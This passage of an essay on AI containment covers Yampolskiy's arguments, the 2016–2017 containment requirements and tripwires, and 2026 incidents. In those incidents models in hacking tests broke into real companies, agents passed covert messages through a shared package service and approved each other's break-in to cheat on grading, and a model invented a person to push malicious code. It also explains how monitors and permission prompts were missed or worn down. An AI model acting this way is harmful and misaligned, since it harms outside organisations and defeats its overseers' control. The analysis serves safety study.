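The capacity condition is easy to meet when a secret is long and only valuable as a whole, since a single bit of a 512-bit encryption key is of little use to a thief. It is very hard to meet when the harm depends on a yes-or-no fact. If half of all customers have a sensitive trait, its entropy is one bit. If only one in a hundred has it, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and the whole channel would have to carry less than that. Even then a faint hint might get through, and Schroeder de Witt accepts that against a strategic sender the condition amounts to removing the channel.

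Schroeder de Witt writes about parties who cooperate against a customer, whereas the scientist in Yampolskiy's cancer example is not conspiring with the AI. The conditions are still a useful test of safe questions. A superintelligence is assumed to be strategic. It needs no private understanding with the scientist, because the question fixes what each answer means. If either cure is equally likely to be the one with a hidden side effect, the AI needs exactly one bit to select it, and the channel provides one. None of the conditions holds, so the one-bit limit alone does not rule out harm.

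The list of permitted answers limits the harm, because the AI cannot choose anything worse than the worst answer on it. A one-bit answer about which cure to test first can do far less damage than a one-bit answer about whether a missile warning is genuine. Reviewers of a safe question should therefore consider what would happen if the AI gave the worst permitted answer, and reject the question if the result would be unacceptable. This is harder than counting bits, because they may not know which answer is worst.

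### From a little more time to a permanent ban

By 2020 Yampolskiy believed that the permanent solution he had hoped for did not exist. He defined the control problem as how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence, and argued that people cannot have both complete safety and complete control.

He illustrated this with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good. The passenger gives up more control at each step in the hope of a better result. Yampolskiy argued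 that explicit control is unsafe, that delegated control is no control at all, and that the arrangements in between trade control for safety without guaranteeing either.

Yampolskiy also offered a proof that explicit control is impossible. If somebody orders an AI to disobey, it breaks the order whatever it does. This shows that no system can carry out every order, including contradictory ones, but confinement does not depend on the AI's obedience. In another proof, he argued that nobody can predict a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent. That may be true of individual decisions, but keepers can know that an answer will be either 0 or 1 without knowing which.

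Much of Yampolskiy's case depends on his requirement of complete safety. He accepted that some kinds of control may be possible in some situations, but argued that partial safety is not enough when a failure could end humanity. His journal article *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defends the same thesis and concludes that people can hope for safer AI, but never for AI that is 100% safe.

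On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy said that controlling a superintelligence would take a "perpetual safety machine" that never slips up, however advanced AI becomes. If a box has a constant 1% chance of failing each year, it is more likely than not to have failed after 69 years. But if its keepers could halve that risk every year, the chance that it would never fail would be about 98%. Yampolskiy has a reason to expect the risk to grow instead, since the AI's abilities would keep growing, but how quickly the keepers could improve their defences is an empirical question that an impossibility proof cannot settle.

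Yampolskiy's opinion of boxing has changed little. The interview covered the same weaknesses that he and Chalmers had described more than a decade earlier, including leaks through observation and social engineering. The show's producers wrote in The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods* that, in his view, measures like boxing "only buy time". He now wants a permanent ban on building general superintelligence, with people developing narrow tools for specific problems instead. He said that a pause would not be enough.

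## Containers in practice, 2016 to 2026

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper called on security researchers to design better confinement. The most direct answer came from Yampolskiy and two younger researchers in *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016). They thought the existing proposals, including Yampolskiy's own restricted questions, were too burdensome for any competitive project to adopt, and asked whether less burdensome measures could still reduce the risk.

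### A container for testing

The 2012 protocol was for people who wanted to keep a superintelligence and use its answers. Babcock and colleagues wrote for developers who have just built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most mental tasks, and need to test it. The system probably has bugs, and it may be more capable than its developers expected. They need to run tests to find out whether it is safe to test, but those tests may also be dangerous.

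Testing also requires the container to keep the developers' observations trustworthy, in addition to stopping the AI from tampering with its surroundings. Lampson's customer only wanted the program not to leak information, but a tester needs accurate information from it. An AI that can edit its own logs could pass any test without leaving the machine. Air-gapping, which means disconnecting the computer from every network, does not prevent this.

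They set six requirements for a container:

- It blocks unintended inputs and outputs, including radio interference and data left over from earlier tests.
- It protects logs and debugging information, so that programmers see the computation the AI really performed.
- It supports tripwires that the AI can neither remove nor inspect in detail.
- It makes runs reproducible, so that developers can replay and study strange behaviour.
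- It allows a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test.
- It prevents separate tests from communicating with each other.

No software available in 2016 met all six. Babcock and colleagues proposed layering existing tools. An AI that broke through one layer would then face another, and developers would have a chance to notice the first break and shut the AI down.

Their main example is an AI that learns to play Super Mario Bros. and whose only goal is a high score. It explores the game thoroughly and treats bugs as ordinary parts of its world. Human players have already exploited such bugs to run their own code inside the game. An AI that did the same could set its score to the largest number the game can store, 2³¹ − 1, or about 2.1 billion. But the software around the game may be able to record larger numbers, so the AI could raise its score further by breaking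 into that too. By then it would have escaped two restricted environments, raising its reward by many orders of magnitude each time. From there it might discover the internet, and through it other Mario games with low scores. The AI escapes because exploiting flaws in its containers raises its score, and it needs no grudge against humans or wish for freedom to do so.

In their next paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy looked more closely at tripwires. They distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as the program modifying itself, from semantic tripwires, which react to the content of the AI's thoughts, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Because an AI with full control of its hardware could turn tripwires off, they recommended placing them behind security boundaries inside the container, where the AI could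 neither disable them nor find out what they were. They also warned that developers might ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to give false alarms.

The guidelines report little progress since 2012. Essentially nobody had worked on stopping an AI from tampering with data or hacking its way onto the internet. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment for running or testing software, and every major sandboxing product the guidelines examined had been found to have critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. The guidelines accept the sceptics' view that containment is not a long-term solution, but present it as a useful way to test AIs that would eventually be safe without it.

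In *Catching Treacherous Turn* (2021), Turchin combined more than 50 ideas into four layers modelled on the defences of a nuclear power plant: safe design, limits on the AI's abilities, isolation, and last-resort ways to stop an AI that has got out. He thought the layers had a fairly good chance of holding a human-level AI but might not hold a superintelligence.

### Told that it was a simulation

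By 2026, AI companies were regularly using isolated environments to measure how well their models could hack, with the usual safeguards against misuse turned off. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, these tests included capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model was given a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to retrieve hidden information.

The container was supposed to cut the models off from the internet, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises, left a connection open. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three resulting break-ins on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, Anthropic found a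 fourth, from January, among transcripts its first search had missed.

In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model recognised the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems, eventually concluded they were real, and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

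In July, Anthropic judged the first three cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the models' own goals or conduct. The models had apparently believed what they were told. By September, Anthropic had come to consider the conduct misaligned, blaming biased reasoning and recklessness, and regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It preliminarily judged the fourth case no more severe than the others.

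The experiments behind this reversal are fairly convincing. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies rated 79% of the pieces as likely signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic then replayed the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model noted that its target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but it acted outside the sandbox about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

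Chalmers imagined AIs that live in a simulation and might work out that a world exists outside it. The Claude models were already in the real world but had been told they were in a simulation. Chalmers wanted designers to remove hints of the real world, but Mythos 5 had many such hints and took them as signs of an elaborate simulation. Chalmers's virtual world is meant to protect people whatever the AIs inside it believe. These tests had no such barrier, and the false belief made an attack easier to justify, because breaking into an imaginary company would hurt nobody.

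This is also a problem for Chalmers's plan to watch AIs in a virtual world before deciding whether to release them. A model may attack everything within reach because it thinks nothing is real, or behave well because it suspects that somebody is watching, and in either case it may act differently outside. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 case in an actual simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models misbehaved roughly 30% of the time. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what the result implied for the real world, and the test left that question unanswered.

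Irregular's tests also caused problems for other developers. In August, Meta said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models unintended internet access, CTV News reported, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Fortune (2026), and said the incident involved neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

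Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Google's explanation that Gemini thought the websites were within the scope of its test and stopped each time it realised that it had reached a real company. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who has kept a running record of these incidents, reports that Google had known about the hacks since July but saw no need to disclose them because Gemini had stopped and done no harm.

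It was better for Gemini to stop than to carry on, but it stopped only after it had got in, and its stopping may have been luck. Anthropic's research model also stopped of its own accord, but when Anthropic replayed that run, the model usually continued its attack. Less is public about what Meta and Google had told their models, so it is harder to judge how reasonable those models' mistakes were.

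### A sandbox that broke

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox while the company was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated, with network access only to an internal service for installing software packages. The agents, separate copies of a model working on separate tasks, were also supposed to have no contact with each other. But they found previously unknown flaws in the package service, reached the internet through it, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the tasks.

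The agents were instructed to exploit the software in their tasks. One noted in its reasoning that this did not include Hugging Face, and paused. Another agent then gave it the go-ahead, and it continued as if someone with authority had approved. Some agents refused to take part. OpenAI judged the conduct misaligned and called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

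The agents coordinated through a channel very like Lampson's storage channels. They could all read from and write to the package service, so they used it as a message board. The first note dates from 12 May. In early July their activity overloaded the service, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages. But the agents could still write to the shared service, and they had a new board by 8 July. A container that met the 2016 requirements would have prevented contact between tests.

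The agents' motive resembled that of the Mario player. OpenAI identified cheating for a better score as a primary cause of the incident, along with the agents' reluctance to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they believed the grading program would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the agents' break-in at another company did not improve their scores.

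OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, a semantic tripwire of the kind described in 2017, but it had not been running them on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's new monitors for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Putting a monitor behind a security boundary would not solve this problem, since Mythos 5 never accessed the monitor. A simpler alarm triggered by any connection to the outside world would be much harder to mislead.

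*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) features an account of GPT-5.6-Cyber defeating a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside a real one. According to the account, an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern AI agent with strong hacking skills because the machine has too many parts that the agent can attack.

### The people around the box

None of these models had to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, as Yudkowsky did in his games. The people in charge mostly failed to notice what was happening. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not understand what this meant. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case.

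People also stop paying attention when they have to make the same decision too often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Many of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not show that users were usually wrong. But an AI may be able to get a harmful request approved just by making it when its gatekeeper is tired.

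An AI can also set out to deceive people, as one did in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so nothing escaped from a sandbox. Willison recounts that Mythos 5 tried to get the maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code, and invented a second person to vouch for it. Somebody spotted the malware and issued a public warning, and the attempt failed. The people involved could inspect the code, but a gatekeeper might be unable to check a superintelligence's promises.

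### The cost of isolation

Babcock and colleagues classified containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, medium containment involves noticeable compromises, and heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do or how easily people can develop it. Yampolskiy's proposal to restrict questions counts as heavy containment. In 2017 Babcock and colleagues predicted that competition would rule out heavy containment, because any developer who used it would fall behind.

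So far they have been right. Companies now sell models as agents that carry out tasks for users, and many of those tasks require access to files and networks. Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused outright to do a year earlier. The company argued that as agents take on work that once needed a person or a whole team, more is lost by not deploying them. It therefore uses sandboxes and restrictions on network traffic to limit the damage an agent can do.

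These containers have deliberate openings, so they again face Lampson's problem of leaks through legitimate channels. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine but must contact Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this permitted connection to steal a user's files. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw and acknowledged that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" while the data got out. Isolation can also make an agent harder to supervise. Business customers found that their security software could not monitor Claude inside the virtual machine.

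Turchin's answer was to use a powerful AI as rarely as possible. If each use has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, 1,000 uses still leave a 90% chance of avoiding one. But a company that sells an agent to the public wants far more uses than the 141,006 test runs in Anthropic's July review. At the same risk per use, even that many would cause about 14 disasters on average, with less than a one in a million chance of avoiding them all.

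Developers will accept some of the drawbacks of isolation after a serious accident. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face incident even though this slowed its research, and in late August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. But those measures mainly protect research and testing, and the agents that companies sell still need network access for much of the work customers pay for.
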